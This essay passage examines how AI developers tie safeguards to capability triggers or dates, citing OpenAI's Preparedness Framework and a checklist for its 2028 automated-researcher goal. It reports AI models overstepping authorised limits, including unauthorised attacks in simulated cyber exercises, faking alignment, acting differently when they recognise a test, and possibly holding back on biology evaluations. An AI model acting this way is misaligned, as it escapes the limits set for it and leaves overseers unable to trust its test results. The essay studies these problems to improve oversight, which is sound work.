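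AI companies have adopted versions of this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections in response. But a group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are required, so the company has a large say in whether it has kept its promise.

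| What happens | Safeguard due by a date | Safeguard due when tests find the capability |
|---|---|---|
| The capability arrives early | The safeguard is late | The safeguard is in time if the developer pauses |
| The capability arrives late | The developer pays for protection it doesn't need yet | The developer pays for little except testing |
| Tests miss the capability | The safeguard still arrives | The developer doesn't know it has to act |
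| The developer resists | Anyone can see that the date has passed | The developer can dispute the test results |

A capability trigger gives little warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated the GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra reached Critical eight weeks later. GPT-6 Astra was below High for AI self-improvement, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks after it, reached at least High. In both cases, a safeguard that takes a year to build would not have been ready for the later model if work had started when the earlier one came out.

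Karnofsky's solution is a buffer, which means acting when tests show that the capability is near. The buffer has to be large if progress is fast. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person 64 hours, and that task length doubles every four months. Work on a safeguard that takes a year to put in place must then begin when models can do eight-hour tasks. If the safeguard takes two years, work must begin when models can do only one-hour tasks and may show little sign of the danger. Deciding when to start therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and the commitment was meant to avoid disagreement over such forecasts.

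Companies might also fail to act when a condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done this, and companies have kept developing them. The argument relies on guessing what people would have promised, and they might have set a higher threshold. Still, people can get used to a capability as it approaches and decide that it no longer justifies a pause, which is a good reason to write the condition down early.

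### When the measurement fails

Two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, gave opposite results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, when given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

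The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced the model. The two sets of tests also covered different situations, so both results may be correct. But a company that had promised to release GPT-6 Astra only if it overstepped less often than its predecessor could have met or missed that condition depending on which test it used.

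Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored slightly lower on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz suspects it was holding back, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology. Mowshowitz's suspicion is hard to confirm, but it means a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

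One response to unclear evidence is to assume the capability is present. In 2025 OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This is cautious, but the resulting restrictions may be unnecessary. It also avoids the problem Britain had with hydrogen heating, where planners hadn't decided what to conclude if the trial never took place.

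Another response is to combine a trigger with a date, so that the safeguard is due by mid-2028 or when tests find the capability, whichever comes first. Suppose the capability has a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2028, and the tests have a 20% chance of missing it. If these are independent, the chance that it arrives before the date and goes unnoticed is only

*0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.*

This assumes that the developer pauses when a test finds the capability. A capability that arrives unexpectedly early may also be harder to test for. In that case, the true figure is between 2% and 10%, and the combination still does better than the date alone.

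### A checklist for a published date

OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is a useful one to check, because other companies and governments may plan around it.

| Question | Answer for March 2028 |
|---|---|
| What kind of date is it? | A soft commitment: OpenAI plans around it but says it may be quite wrong |
| Can outsiders check whether OpenAI has met it? | No, because OpenAI hasn't said how long the tasks must be or how much human help it allows |
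| How likely is it? | OpenAI has given no probability |
| What has to happen first? | Agents must complete much longer tasks alone and come up with more of the research ideas |
| Which signposts would show that it is off course? | Success rates by task length would, but OpenAI hasn't said what they should be along the way |
| Who gains from it? | OpenAI, which is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and plans to go public next year |
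| Has it moved? | Not since autumn 2025, and OpenAI says it met the "intern" date set at the same time, by its own measurements |

The missing definition is the most serious fault. Without it, a probability would mean little, and OpenAI could choose in 2028 what counts as success. OpenAI's financial interest is a reason to want someone else to do the checking, though it doesn't make the date wrong.

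The list of prerequisites should also include safeguards. An automated AI researcher would presumably come close to the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development. If those take two years to build, work on them should have started by March 2026 to be ready by March 2028. Even someone who thinks the 2028 date is far too early can ask OpenAI how much of that work is done.

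A better version of the date, with invented figures, might read: "We estimate a 30% chance that by March 2028 our agents, working alone, will complete half of a random sample of month-long research tasks. An outside body will choose the sample. We expect them to complete half of two-day tasks by June 2027, and will publish a new estimate if they don't. We will not let them run research unsupervised until our safeguards have passed independent tests."
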